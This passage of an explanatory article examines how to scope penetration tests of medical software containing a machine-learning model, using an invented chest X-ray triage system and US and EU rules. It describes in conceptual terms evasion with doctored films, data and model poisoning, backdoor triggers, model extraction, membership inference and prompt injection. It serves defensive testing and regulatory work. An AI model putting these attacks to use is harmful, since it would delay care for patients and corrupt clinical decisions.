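# Scoping Penetration Tests for Medical Software That Contains a Machine-Learning Model

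## What a penetration test is, and what changes when the device contains a model

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a product, which the testers then report with evidence. Makers of medical devices commission these tests to learn whether an attacker could take over the device, read patient data or stop it working. The method was developed for ordinary software, in which a programmer writes the rules the program follows. Some medical devices now also contain a trained model, whose behaviour comes from examples. For instance, a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays is trained on a large collection of labelled films, without a programmer writing a rule for what a collapsed lung looks like.

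Specialists disagree about what a penetration test of an AI-enabled medical device should cover. Some think the testers must also try to fool the model, while others regard that as a different job for different people. They also disagree about whether a test of the finished product could show that someone had corrupted the images from which the model learned. These are all disputes about scope, the written statement of what the testers will attack, with what access and for how long, and what they will leave out and why.

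### What the testers do, and what the scope fixes

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008 and still cited, divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the testers agree the rules and goals with the organisation's management before any testing begins. In discovery, they gather information, list the services they can reach, and check what they find against databases of known vulnerabilities and their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit each suspected weakness to confirm that it is real. A successful exploit seldom gives full control, but it tends to give a little more access, which the testers use for another round of discovery. In most tests, they are looking for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. Reporting runs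 alongside the other phases and usually ends in a document that describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and proposes a remedy.

A scope has to name the targets. In *Medical Device Penetration Testing Goes Beyond Cyber*, a report from UL Solutions, which sells such tests, Fernando separates network tests from product tests. A network test covers an organisation's machines and the connections among them. A product test treats one device as a system with internal components, operating states and an intended use. The two are harder to separate when the manufacturer's software runs partly on a hospital's server and partly in a data centre that a third company owns. NIST tells testers to check that the public addresses on their target list belong to the organisation that authorised the test.

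The scope also sets how much access the testers get. In an outsider test, they get little more than a network address. In an insider test, they start with the account and knowledge of an ordinary employee, or sometimes of an administrator. Tests are also called black-box when the testers know only what an outsider sees, white-box when they have the design documents and the code, and grey-box when they have something in between. Fernando recommends combining black-box and white-box testing where the budget allows, because each yields information the other does not.

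Security firms and machine-learning researchers use "white-box" differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on models, uses the term for an attacker who knows the training data, the model's architecture and the settings of the training run. A security firm would call a test white-box if the tester had all the device's source code but had never seen the model file, while a machine-learning researcher would consider that less than white-box access. A scope can avoid this confusion by listing the actual files the tester will receive.

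The length of a test depends mostly on budget, since the work is slow and needs experts. Fernando would call a test complete only when the testers have compromised the asset or run out of resources. A clean report therefore means that these testers, with this access, did not get in during the time they had. It provides no evidence about anything the scope excluded, so the exclusions and the reasons for them should be in writing. Otherwise, a reader who sees no finding about the model cannot tell whether the testers failed to fool it or never tried.

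A test also has rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), in a bulletin about its guide, described as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. They may forbid certain tools, restrict testing to certain hours, or require testers to stop before a step that would cause damage. The guide warns that a test can damage a system or leave it inoperable, and that experienced testers reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. For a medical device, this is a strong reason to test a separate installation that is not used for patient care.

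The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of US health agencies and industry, published the consensus paper *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing* in 2026 because manufacturers had been working from "a patchwork of vendor-specific methods". The paper describes scoping as defining the attack surfaces (the points at which an attacker can put data in or take data out), the system boundaries and the relevant threat scenarios.

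### Scanning, fuzzing and performance validation

Manufacturers run several other tests that people confuse with a penetration test. One is a vulnerability scan, in which a program compares the software it finds with a catalogue of known flaws. Scans are fast, but NIST notes that they raise many false alarms and miss some flaws. A scan also checks only whether a flaw might exist, while a penetration tester has to show that the flaw can be exploited.

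Fuzz testing means sending software large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. Somebody must then work out whether an attacker could use the resulting crashes and odd behaviour, so Fernando treats fuzzing as one of the steps whose results feed into the penetration test.

Performance validation differs more from a penetration test. It shows that the device works for its intended use on independent clinical data, for example by measuring what share of films showing a collapsed lung the software marks as urgent. The films come from patients as they present, and nobody picks or alters them to make the software fail. If the software catches 95 per cent, no one controls which films are among the 5 per cent it misses. An attacker who could cause a miss on a chosen patient would create a very different risk, which the 95 per cent figure does not measure. The US Food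 and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar point about ordinary software faults in its 2026 guidance on device cybersecurity. A fault that occurs occasionally in normal use may carry an acceptable risk until someone learns to trigger it continuously.

### An example device

The device described below is invented. It is chest X-ray triage software that sorts films so that the radiologist reads the most urgent ones first. The radiologist still reads every film.

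A hospital X-ray machine produces an image in DICOM, the standard format for storing and sending medical images, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital's image archive. The PACS forwards a copy of each chest X-ray to a gateway, a small program from the manufacturer that runs on a hospital server. The gateway checks the file, replaces the patient's name with a code and sends the image over an encrypted connection to the manufacturer's cloud service. There, one component unpacks the file and scales the image to a standard size, and an image classifier (the model) returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an urgent condition. A simple rule turns the score into a priority, "urgent" or "routine". The service sends the priority back to the gateway, which writes it to the radiologist's worklist.

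The system also has two slower flows. In the first, the manufacturer sends software updates to the gateway and installs new versions of the model in the cloud. In the second, the customer hospitals send films and the radiologists' reports on them to the manufacturer's training store once a year. The manufacturer derives labels from the reports, retrains the model on the enlarged collection and releases the new version to all customers.

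### A conventional finding and a model finding

Suppose the gateway has a buffer overflow, which NIST lists among the weaknesses that penetration tests typically exploit. When the gateway reads a DICOM file's header, one routine copies the name of the hospital department into a block of memory with room for 64 characters, without checking the name's length. Fuzzing shows that certain overlong headers crash the gateway. A tester works out where the surplus characters land in memory and builds a file in which they form instructions that the server executes. The tester's code now runs with all the gateway's privileges, including write access to the worklist, so the tester can move any patient at that hospital to the bottom of the queue. The report contains the file, the steps and a screenshot. The developers add a length check, and the tester closes the finding after confirming that the corrected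 version rejects the same file. Neither the testing nor the fix requires anyone to know what a chest X-ray looks like.

Now suppose the tester takes a film of a collapsed lung, computes changes to the brightness of many pixels that are too small for a person to notice, and sends the altered film. The file is valid DICOM. The PACS forwards it, the gateway accepts it, and the cloud service unpacks and scales it. The model performs its calculations correctly but returns a wrongly low score of 0.08, so the worklist shows "routine" and the patient waits. Every component has worked as its programmers intended, the film came in through the usual channel, nobody gained a privilege, and the logs show an ordinary case.

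*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026), a preprint, bases its argument on the contrast between conventional penetration tests and attacks on a model's behaviour. In its account, a conventional test typically succeeds by causing a discrete change of state, such as opening a file, gaining a privilege or stopping a service. An attack on behaviour may leave the infrastructure intact and succeed only some of the time. The paper does not count every mistake by a model as a penetration, so one surprising output proves little. It requires a feasible path for the attacker, an explicit threat model (a structured account of who might attack, by what route, with what access and to what effect), observable behaviour, and the violation of something the system exists to do.

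An attack on a model can be as repeatable as a conventional exploit. Some conventional exploits depend on split-second timing and fail on most attempts, while an image classifier with fixed parameters will normally return the same score each time it is given the same doctored film. It is less certain how well the attack would work on other films. If the tester fools the model on three films out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate on similar films runs from about 7 to about 65 per cent. A useful report also gives the model's error rate on the same films before they were altered, because a film that the model would have misclassified anyway is not evidence that the attack worked.

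| | Conventional finding | Model finding |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The tester reaches a state that the design forbids, such as running code on the gateway | The model gives a clinically wrong output, by a path that an attacker could use |
| Repeatability | The same steps normally work again on the same version | The same film normally works again on the same model; for other films there is only a success rate under stated conditions |
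| Who can judge the result | A security tester, from the state of the system | A radiologist, or a trusted reference diagnosis, together with someone who understands the model |
| What a fix looks like | A change to code or settings, after which the exploit fails | Retraining, checks on inputs, tighter control over who can send films, or human review, after which the success rate should fall |

The baseline skills NIST lists for penetration testers are networking, operating systems, exploits and evading detection. A team with only those skills could write up the buffer overflow without help, but could not judge whether a "routine" label on a given film was an error, a defensible call or a danger to the patient.

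Fixes differ even more, to my reader's likely surprise less in cost than in certainty.

A length check stops the overlong field, and anyone can confirm that it works. Vassilev and colleagues write that the learning algorithms in common use lack the kind of security proofs available in cryptography, and that many defences are used only because they appear to work, until someone finds a way round them. Retraining can also change the model's scores on every film, doctored or not, so the manufacturer has to repeat at least part of the performance validation.

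One attack can also involve both kinds of finding. If someone steals the cloud service's credentials and swaps the model file, the break-in is conventional, but the result is a wrong priority on the worklist. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that this sort of compromise remains a powerful way to corrupt a model's behaviour.

### The attack classes

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on models by when the attacker acts, during training or after deployment, and by what the attacker controls. That may be the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs to the finished model, or only the ability to send queries and read the answers. They leave attacks on the surrounding platform, such as exploiting the buffer overflow in the gateway, to conventional cybersecurity. They also do not count plain inaccuracy as an attack, so their taxonomy excludes a collapsed lung that the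 model misses without an attacker's interference.

Evasion happens after deployment. The attacker alters or crafts an input so that the model gives a wrong output. Such an input is called an adversarial input, or an "adversarial example" in the taxonomy, and the doctored film is one. The taxonomy calls control over these inputs "testing data control", which can mislead because "testing data" here means whatever the finished model receives in use.

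Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker who controls part of the data that the manufacturer uses to train, tune or update the model inserts or changes records. The attacker may want the model to perform worse in general or to fail on a few chosen cases. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker cannot change the labels and alters only the images. In model poisoning, a related attack, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly or supplies a tampered component. In the triage product, poisoned data would arrive with the yearly films from customer hospitals, while a poisoned model could come from a supplier or through the release process.

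A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The taxonomy's example is a small square of white pixels that makes an image model return the label the attacker wants. Usually the attacker plants the trigger in the training data and then places it in an input after deployment, but an attacker who controls the training code can also use that to plant the backdoor. A well-made trigger is rare in normal use, and the model behaves properly on images without it, so a performance study would not detect the backdoor.

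Other attacks extract information from the model without changing it. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to learn the model's architecture or parameters. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the attacker cannot make an exact copy but may be able to build a different model that performs about as well. The manufacturer then loses intellectual property, and the attacker can practice evasion on the new model in private.

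Model inversion reconstructs what is typical of a class in the training data. Applied to the triage model, it might yield a blurred, generic picture of an urgent chest film rather than an actual patient's film. In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. A common method uses the model's error on that record. Training lowers the error on the examples it includes, so an unusually small error suggests that the manufacturer trained on the record. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance when the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease.

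Prompt injection affects language models and vision-language models, which receive instructions and data in the same input. The attacker supplies text or image content that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, either by typing it into the prompt (direct injection) or by planting it in a document, web page or other material that the model will read later (indirect injection). The triage classifier takes in pixels and returns a number, so it has no instructions to override. The device would have instructions that an attacker could try to override if the manufacturer added a language model that read the referring doctor's notes or drafted the radiologist's report.

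## What regulators and standards ask a security test to cover

Neither US law nor FDA guidance states that a penetration test of an AI-enabled device must include an attempt to fool the model. The EU's AI Act requires many manufacturers to protect their models against that kind of attack, but does not name penetration testing as the way to check the protection. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the scope and defend it to a regulator, who may well ask about the model.

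These texts differ in how binding they are. Manufacturers must obey statutes. In final guidance, the FDA recommends ways to meet the statute, and it uses "should" for suggestions rather than requirements. Draft guidance is a proposal on which the FDA invites comments. Outside organisations write the standards, and manufacturers choose whether to follow them. The FDA recognises some standards, and manufacturers can declare in a submission that their device conforms to those.

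### The statute

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to a "cyber device". A device qualifies if it includes software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, if it can connect to the internet, and if it has technical features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The triage product meets all three conditions, since its gateway sends every film to a cloud service.

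Anyone who applies to market a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The applicant must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The broadest duty is to maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". Under the same clause, the manufacturer must release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

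Section 524B mentions neither penetration tests nor machine learning. It requires applicants to include any information the Secretary of Health and Human Services may require to ensure that the device meets the section's cybersecurity requirements, and it allows the Secretary to add requirements by regulation. An FDA reviewer who asks how a manufacturer tested a model against attack relies on this general power to require information.

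The phrase "related systems" matters when a manufacturer retrains its product. The FDA takes it to include elements that the manufacturer controls, such as update servers and connections to hospital networks. The triage product's cloud service clearly fits. The training store is not among the agency's examples, but the manufacturer controls it too and will use its data to train next year's model, so it is hard to argue that the store is irrelevant to the device's security.

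### The final guidance on testing

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the current final guidance. It made minor changes to the June 2025 version it replaced. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the new version replaces references to the FDA's old quality system rule with references to its successor, which relies largely on the international standard ISO 13485. The guidance's general principles apply the FDA's security objectives to devices containing AI, but its section on testing does not mention AI.

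The FDA recommends four kinds of testing: security requirements, threat mitigation, vulnerability and penetration testing. Any of them could cover a machine-learning model, but the choice matters in practice because only penetration testing has a prescribed form of report.

Security requirements testing shows that the developers built every security requirement in the design. Under this heading, rather than under penetration testing, the agency also asks for evidence of the manufacturer's "boundary analysis and rationale for their boundary assumptions". It does not define boundary analysis there, but in its recommendations on system architecture it asks for diagrams that define security domains, boundaries, critical user roles and external interfaces. The manufacturer therefore presumably has to draw a line around the system it is responsible for and justify its position. Suppose the triage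 manufacturer draws the line at the gateway and leaves out the PACS because the hospital runs it. The manufacturer is then making an assumption about the films that cross the line, perhaps that they are genuine. The model depends on that assumption far more than the gateway does, because the gateway can defend itself against a malformed file from any sender, while the model has much less defence against a well-formed file with altered pixels.

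Threat mitigation testing shows that the device's protective measures work against the threats in the manufacturer's threat models. The agency wants those threat models to come from four "views" of the architecture, each with diagrams and explanatory text. The global system view shows the device with all its internal and external connections. The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could injure many people at once. The updatability and patchability view shows the path of an update from the manufacturer to the device. Security use case views cover every function through which a compromise could affect safety or effectiveness, and the agency's examples include reporting diagnostic results.

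The triage model belongs in all four views. One copy in the cloud scores the films of every customer hospital, so a swapped or poisoned model could harm patients at all of them. Each retrained version is an update, and the score determines what the radiologist sees first. If the manufacturer's threat model includes doctored films and the developers have added an input check to catch them, the agency recommends that the manufacturer provide evidence that the check works. That evidence can come from a separate experiment, because the recommendation does not require the experiment to be part of the penetration test.

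Vulnerability testing includes fuzz testing, analyzing the attack surface, scanning for known vulnerabilities, inspecting the components inside compiled files, and analyzing the code, including a search for passwords that developers have written into it. It also includes "vulnerability chaining", which means combining weaknesses that are minor on their own. The item closest to an attack on a model is the testing of "abuse or misuse cases, malformed and unexpected inputs". This more naturally refers to software that fails on an odd file, because the agency puts robustness and fuzz testing directly under this item, and software testers normally use both terms for crashes and faulty handling of input. A doctored film is not malformed, and although one could call it unexpected because the training data may contain nothing like it, a manufacturer who relied on the passage to justify leaving out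 doctored films would have a reasonable case.

For penetration testing, the agency recommends tests that "focus on discovering and exploiting security vulnerabilities in the product". The report should contain five elements:

- the independence and technical expertise of the testers
- the scope of testing
- the duration of testing
- the methods employed
- the results, findings and observations

The manufacturer should also state who did the testing and how independent they were of the developers. Some cases may need an outside firm, and the agency then asks for that firm's original report. The manufacturer adds its own assessment of the findings, with reasons for any that it will not fix or will fix later. If it postpones a fix, it should state in the submission the expected release date, whether devices released in the meantime will receive the update, and how long the update will take to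 reach them. These details about postponed fixes would matter a lot for a finding about the model, since retraining may take months.

None of the five elements specifies what must be in scope. A report that covers the gateway, the cloud interface and the worklist connection, and lists the model as excluded, still contains a scope of testing. A reviewer may not accept that scope, because the agency expects the documentation to scale with the device's cybersecurity risk and asks for the reasoning behind the boundary. If the manufacturer includes the model, the element on expertise requires it to show that the testers were competent to attack one, and a list of network security certificates would not show that.

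Although the guidance is non-binding, manufacturers cannot safely ignore it. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In one FDA example, alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. The agency may ask for more performance data, and if the data are inadequate, it would likely find the device not substantially equivalent, which would keep it off the market by this route.

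### What the draft on AI-enabled devices adds

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with models directly. The agency issued it on 7 January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation" and had not finalised it by autumn 2026. The draft's cybersecurity section refers readers to the 2023 version of the general cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice, so a manufacturer who follows the draft has to look up the corresponding recommendations in the February 2026 version.

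The section lists seven examples of AI risks that a cyberattack could affect. The last column of the table applies them to the triage product.

| Risk | What the attacker does, in the FDA's account | How it might look in the triage product |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Injects inauthentic or maliciously modified data | Altered films or reports arrive with a hospital's yearly contribution |
| Model inversion or stealing | Uses forged or altered data to infer details of the model or copy it | Someone with access to the cloud service submits thousands of films and trains a copy on the scores |
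| Model evasion | Crafts or modifies inputs so that the model classifies them wrongly | A doctored film of a collapsed lung comes back as "routine" |
| Data leakage | Exploits vulnerabilities to reach sensitive training or input data | An intruder downloads films from the training store |
| Overfitting | Deliberately overfits the model, which leaves it more exposed to adversarial attack | Forged records tie the retrained model to quirks of its training films |
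| Model bias | Manipulates training data, exploits a known bias or plants a backdoor | The model begins to miss collapsed lungs in one group of patients |
| Performance drift | Changes the underlying data, for example by shifting inputs slightly over time | Someone alters the image processing at a hospital little by little, and the scores get worse |

The list mixes attacks with problems that can also occur without an attacker. Models overfit, drift and show bias in ordinary development and use, and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not include any of the three as a class of attack. The list mentions backdoors only as one way of producing bias, but an attacker could also use one to make the model miss a single patient's collapsed lung. It omits prompt injection, which would matter if the manufacturer added a language model, though the agency says its examples are not exhaustive.

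A tester could try to bring about some of these risks but could do very little about others. Evasion requires one film and a way to submit it, while drift happens through small changes over months. A penetration test lasting a few weeks therefore could not fulfill a scope to "test the seven FDA risks."

The passage on testing, which is one sentence and two bullet points, says applicants should explain how the cybersecurity testing "is appropriate to address the risks associated with the model", with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. A strict reader could take this to mean that both tests must target the model, since the testing must address the model's risks. A more lenient reader would apply the sentence to the cybersecurity testing as a whole, so that the manufacturer could run an ordinary penetration test of the gateway and the cloud service, test doctored films in a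 separate study, and explain how the two complement each other. The manufacturer could perhaps even argue that the penetration test addresses the model's risks by showing that outsiders cannot reach the model.

The wording slightly favours the lenient reading. The agency asks for an explanation and leaves the method, the attacker's access and the measure of success to the manufacturer. The drafters clearly had adversarial attacks in mind, since they recommend adversarial training, in which developers train a model on doctored examples so that it learns to resist them, but they did not include adversarial testing in their list of minimum tests. Under any reading, though, a submission that contained an ordinary penetration test and no explanation of how it relates to the model would fall short of the draft.

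Two other requests in the draft could indirectly bring attacks on the model into the testing. The FDA wants the threat modelling and risk assessment to cover what is specific to the AI, and it wants at least one security use case view to do the same. Under the final guidance, the manufacturer has to test its controls against the threats identified in those views. A manufacturer that includes a doctored film as a threat in a use case view therefore has to test its defence against it in some way.

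The controls that the FDA suggests show why such tests are worth having. Against evasion, it proposes adversarial training and strict checks that inputs conform to expected patterns, though it warns that adversarial training can reduce a model's accuracy. Against poisoning, it proposes validating, authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, and protecting records with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. It would reveal that someone had altered a film inside the training store, but not that someone had altered it at the hospital before the manufacturer computed the hash. A penetration tester needs no knowledge of machine learning to check whether the store enforces its hashes and access rules.

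The draft covers ordinary variation in the inputs separately, under performance validation. There, the agency asks for results broken down by clinical site, image-acquisition equipment and patient group. When feasible, it also wants to know whether the device gives consistent results on repeated measurements, and manufacturers may use simulated or contrived data for this. If the triage model performs poorly on films from one make of X-ray machine, that is a question for the validation study because no attack is involved. But the same weakness may help an attacker, who can imitate that machine, and the agency does not say in the draft which team should follow that up.

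### Retraining and change control

In its final guidance, the FDA sorts device changes by whether they are likely to affect cybersecurity. New encryption, new connections and a new update mechanism may affect it. Changes unlikely to affect it could include changes in materials, changes in sterilisation methods and "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity".

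The triage product's yearly retraining fits those words well, because the new model takes the same images and returns the same kind of score, and only its parameters differ. If such a change needs a submission, the manufacturer may send fewer documents: the vulnerability plan or a reference to an earlier one, a statement about critical vulnerabilities and any that it has fixed, and the software bill of materials. The agency's list does not include a new penetration test report.

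This is sensible for conventional security, because new parameters do not create a buffer overflow in the gateway, but it looks like a gap for the model. Retraining brings a year's worth of outside data into the product, and the FDA's draft lists data poisoning first among its examples of AI risks. The agency writes only that such changes "could" be unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it intends to consider known cybersecurity concerns whatever the type of change. A manufacturer should therefore not count on a reviewer treating new training data like a new sterilisation method.

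Under section 515C of the same Act, the FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. In its guidance on these plans for AI, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. As long as the manufacturer stays within the plan, it can release a retrained model without a new submission. The plan is therefore the main place to commit to repeating security tests on the retrained model. Without that commitment, the regulator may see no security evidence about the model until some other change calls for a submission.

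Timing is a simpler problem. The FDA recommends security testing at regular intervals after release, in proportion to the risk, and gives annual testing as an example. If the testers work in March and the manufacturer releases a retrained model in April, the latest results about doctored films would concern a model that nobody uses for most of the year, while the findings about the gateway would still be valid. Testing each new model shortly before its release would solve this at little cost.

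### CR515 and the questions that reviewers ask

*Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), usually called CR515, is a 26-page consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology. A consensus report carries less authority than a full standard. AAMI (2026) explained that its committee chose this form because the threats were developing quickly and a consensus report takes less time to produce.

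The FDA's database of recognised standards lists CR515 with complete recognition, dated 22 December 2025. The formal notice came later, and 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, gives the effective date as 19 February 2026. Recognition lets manufacturers cite CR515 in a submission but does not make it compulsory. Reviewers can reasonably expect manufacturers to know the threats it lists.

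The list has 15 types of threat, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies. The firm names poisoning of data and models, evasion by crafted inputs, model inversion and membership inference, attacks on the integrity of outputs, and attacks through the supply chain of machine-learning libraries and other third-party components. Some of these are familiar to penetration testers. For example, an attack on output integrity could change the triage score from 0.92 to 0.08 after the model calculates it and before the worklist receives it, and to test for this, the tester only has to intercept or alter a message. Compromised libraries are also an old problem, whether or not they do machine learning.

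*AAMI CR515:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, explains that CR515 covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently. The report is meant to supplement AAMI SW96, a standard on managing the security risks of devices in general. A manufacturer that took its scope from CR515 alone could therefore miss the overflow in the gateway, while one that used only the testing section of the FDA's final guidance could miss the doctored film. The manufacturer still has to decide which of the listed threats are realistic for its device and whether a penetration test, a laboratory study or an audit is the best way to examine each.

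Hogan Lovells also reports a "dramatic increase" in the number of cybersecurity questions from the FDA that are specific to AI devices. This is some of the most direct evidence of what reviewers want, but it is weak because the firm gives no counts, quotes no questions, and has an interest in persuading manufacturers that they need advice. Its examples are data management and control, data poisoning, and access to personal data, none of which involves fooling a finished model (evasion). Reviewers may still ask about evasion, since these are only examples, but the article doesn't show that they require a penetration test to cover it.

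The firm adds that some companies are surprised to get detailed questions about products that do not connect to the internet and have only a single USB port, for example. However, the FDA's final guidance counts a USB port among the features that give a device the ability to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer does not intend it to be connected. A manufacturer could easily make a similar mistake about a model. It may regard the input to its classifier as a closed path from the X-ray machine, while a reviewer sees a file that arrives over a hospital network.

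Hogan Lovells describes the FDA's draft and CR515 together as a "comprehensive framework". They are the two most specific US texts on the subject, but the FDA's is a draft and CR515 is voluntary. A manufacturer would be wise to follow both, although neither is legally binding.

### The MDIC paper

In 2026, MDIC published a paper on penetration testing of medical devices that includes a part on scoping. FDA staff took part in the working group, and the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists the paper under 29 June 2026. But MDIC states in its press release that the contents are not FDA guidance, an FDA position or an enforceable requirement.

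According to MDIC's summary, the paper gives advice on scoping, choosing qualified testers and turning findings into decisions about risk. The summary lists cloud services, Bluetooth, hospital networks and digital interfaces as the connections that expose devices to attack. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions AI, machine learning or models. The paper may still cover them, but the omission suggests that attacks on models were not what the working group most wanted to advertise.

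When MDIC set up the group, it proposed several topics that bear on the dispute, including how penetration testing relates to the validation of software and devices, and how threat scenarios could direct the testers. Doctored films raise both questions, because a test that uses them resembles a validation study in its method and a penetration test in its purpose. General advice on where validation stops and penetration testing starts would therefore help makers of AI-enabled devices, even if it didn't mention models.

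### The European Union

European law also has general rules for all medical devices and newer rules for AI. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management including information security, and verification and validation. Manufacturers must also set out minimum requirements for IT security, including protection against unauthorised access. The Regulation does not mention penetration tests.

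The cybersecurity guidance MDCG 2019-16 fills some of the gap. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the EU member states, published it in December 2019. It calls testing the primary means of verifying and validating security, and lists security feature testing, fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing as possible methods, all of which are general software methods. The guidance is not legally binding, but the private bodies that certify devices in Europe use such documents when they assess a manufacturer's file.

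IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard on the security of health software throughout its life cycle, is more systematic. It requires security requirements testing, threat mitigation testing, vulnerability testing and penetration testing. The FDA uses the same four names, and both lists follow IEC 62443-4-1, an earlier standard for industrial control systems. The FDA names both standards among those that may partially meet its recommendations on testing, so a manufacturer can organise one set of tests for both markets. The lists' shared origin also helps explain why trained models are hard to place in them, because the earlier standard was designed for factory controllers, whose behaviour programmers had written down.

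The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, expressly addresses attacks on models. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. This statutory duty goes further than anything in US law, and a manufacturer bound by it could not simply disclaim responsibility for maliciously altered medical images.

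Even so, Article 15(5) requires protective measures, not a particular test. Article 55 explicitly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but Article 15 has no such wording. This does not mean that makers of medical devices may skip the testing, since it is difficult to show that a measure against evasion works without trying to evade it. The manufacturer may do this in a penetration test, in a separate robustness study or in both. The Act also treats attacks separately from ordinary disturbances. Article 15(4) covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, much as the FDA's draft covers variation between sites and machines under performance validation.

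The Act as adopted counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The triage product would meet this test because the Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need such an assessment. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board explained in joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) that the two laws apply side by side and that manufacturers may combine the documentation. The triage manufacturer could put its evidence about doctored films in the same technical file as its penetration test report.

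The original Act would have applied these duties to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

Manufacturers also need to check whether Article 15 will bind them directly. In the Act as adopted, the Medical Device Regulation appears in Section A of Annex I, which lists the product laws to which the high-risk requirements apply in full. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to Section B, where those requirements would apply to a product only through rules made under its sectoral law. A manufacturer planning a test for 2028 should check the current text of Annex I before citing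 Article 15(5) as the reason for attacking the model. The Medical Device Regulation already requires state-of-the-art software security, regardless of which section it is listed in.

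## The two opposed views on whether testers must try to fool the model

The rules let the manufacturer decide the scope of a penetration test, and there are two opposed views on what it should be. Under a narrow scope, testers attack the software, interfaces and infrastructure around the model, and the manufacturer deals with the model's errors in performance validation. Under a wide scope, testers also try to make the model give a wrong output, and supporters consider a test incomplete without this.

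Nobody in the device industry seems to have argued for the narrow scope in print. Practice implies it, because a conventional test leaves out the model unless somebody adds it to the contract. Blue Goat Cyber's *AI Medical Device Security and Penetration Testing*, a service page from a firm that tests devices for FDA submissions, shows how a client could buy a test in which nobody tries to fool the model. The firm excludes clinical performance validation and runs only the adversarial tests agreed with the client. Its checks for the model's interface cover logins, malicious files, the handling of outputs and model extraction, while evasion appears only in a separate list of deliverables. The firm does not advocate leaving evasion out, and it warns that traditional tests miss what is specific to AI.

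The best arguments for the narrow scope come from researchers who study image recognition, spam and phishing, and were mostly writing about other subjects than penetration tests.

### Errors and exploits

A penetration tester has to show that an attacker could exploit a weakness, but a trained model makes mistakes without any attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will get the next input wrong. Every model with an error rate above zero is open to this attack. Suppose the triage software misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs. A tester who submits 200 films of collapsed lungs will find about ten misses, but the manufacturer will learn nothing new, because the validation study already measured the miss rate more accurately.

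Reporting such misses as security findings could even do harm, because the manufacturer might respond by training the model to resist doctored images, which would make it somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended image model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. It seems very unlikely that one chest X-ray in fourteen is doctored. If the defence lowered the triage software's detection rate by one percentage point, it would delay ten more of every thousand patients with a collapsed lung, even if no one ever attacked the software.

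Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this reasoning, and the paper includes his dissent. He argues that the volume of errors is seldom what matters, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by different models. By that standard, a tester who can reliably turn correctly scored films into misses has found a weakness that the validation study does not measure.

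The objection is strong against a tester who only looks for mistakes, and much weaker against one who starts with films the model reads correctly. The warning about lost accuracy is sound, but it applies to only one remedy. Tighter control over who can send films to the gateway does not reduce the model's accuracy.

### Who can judge the film

Security testers alone cannot judge whether a "routine" label is wrong, and Blue Goat Cyber leaves the evaluation of clinical risk to the manufacturer.

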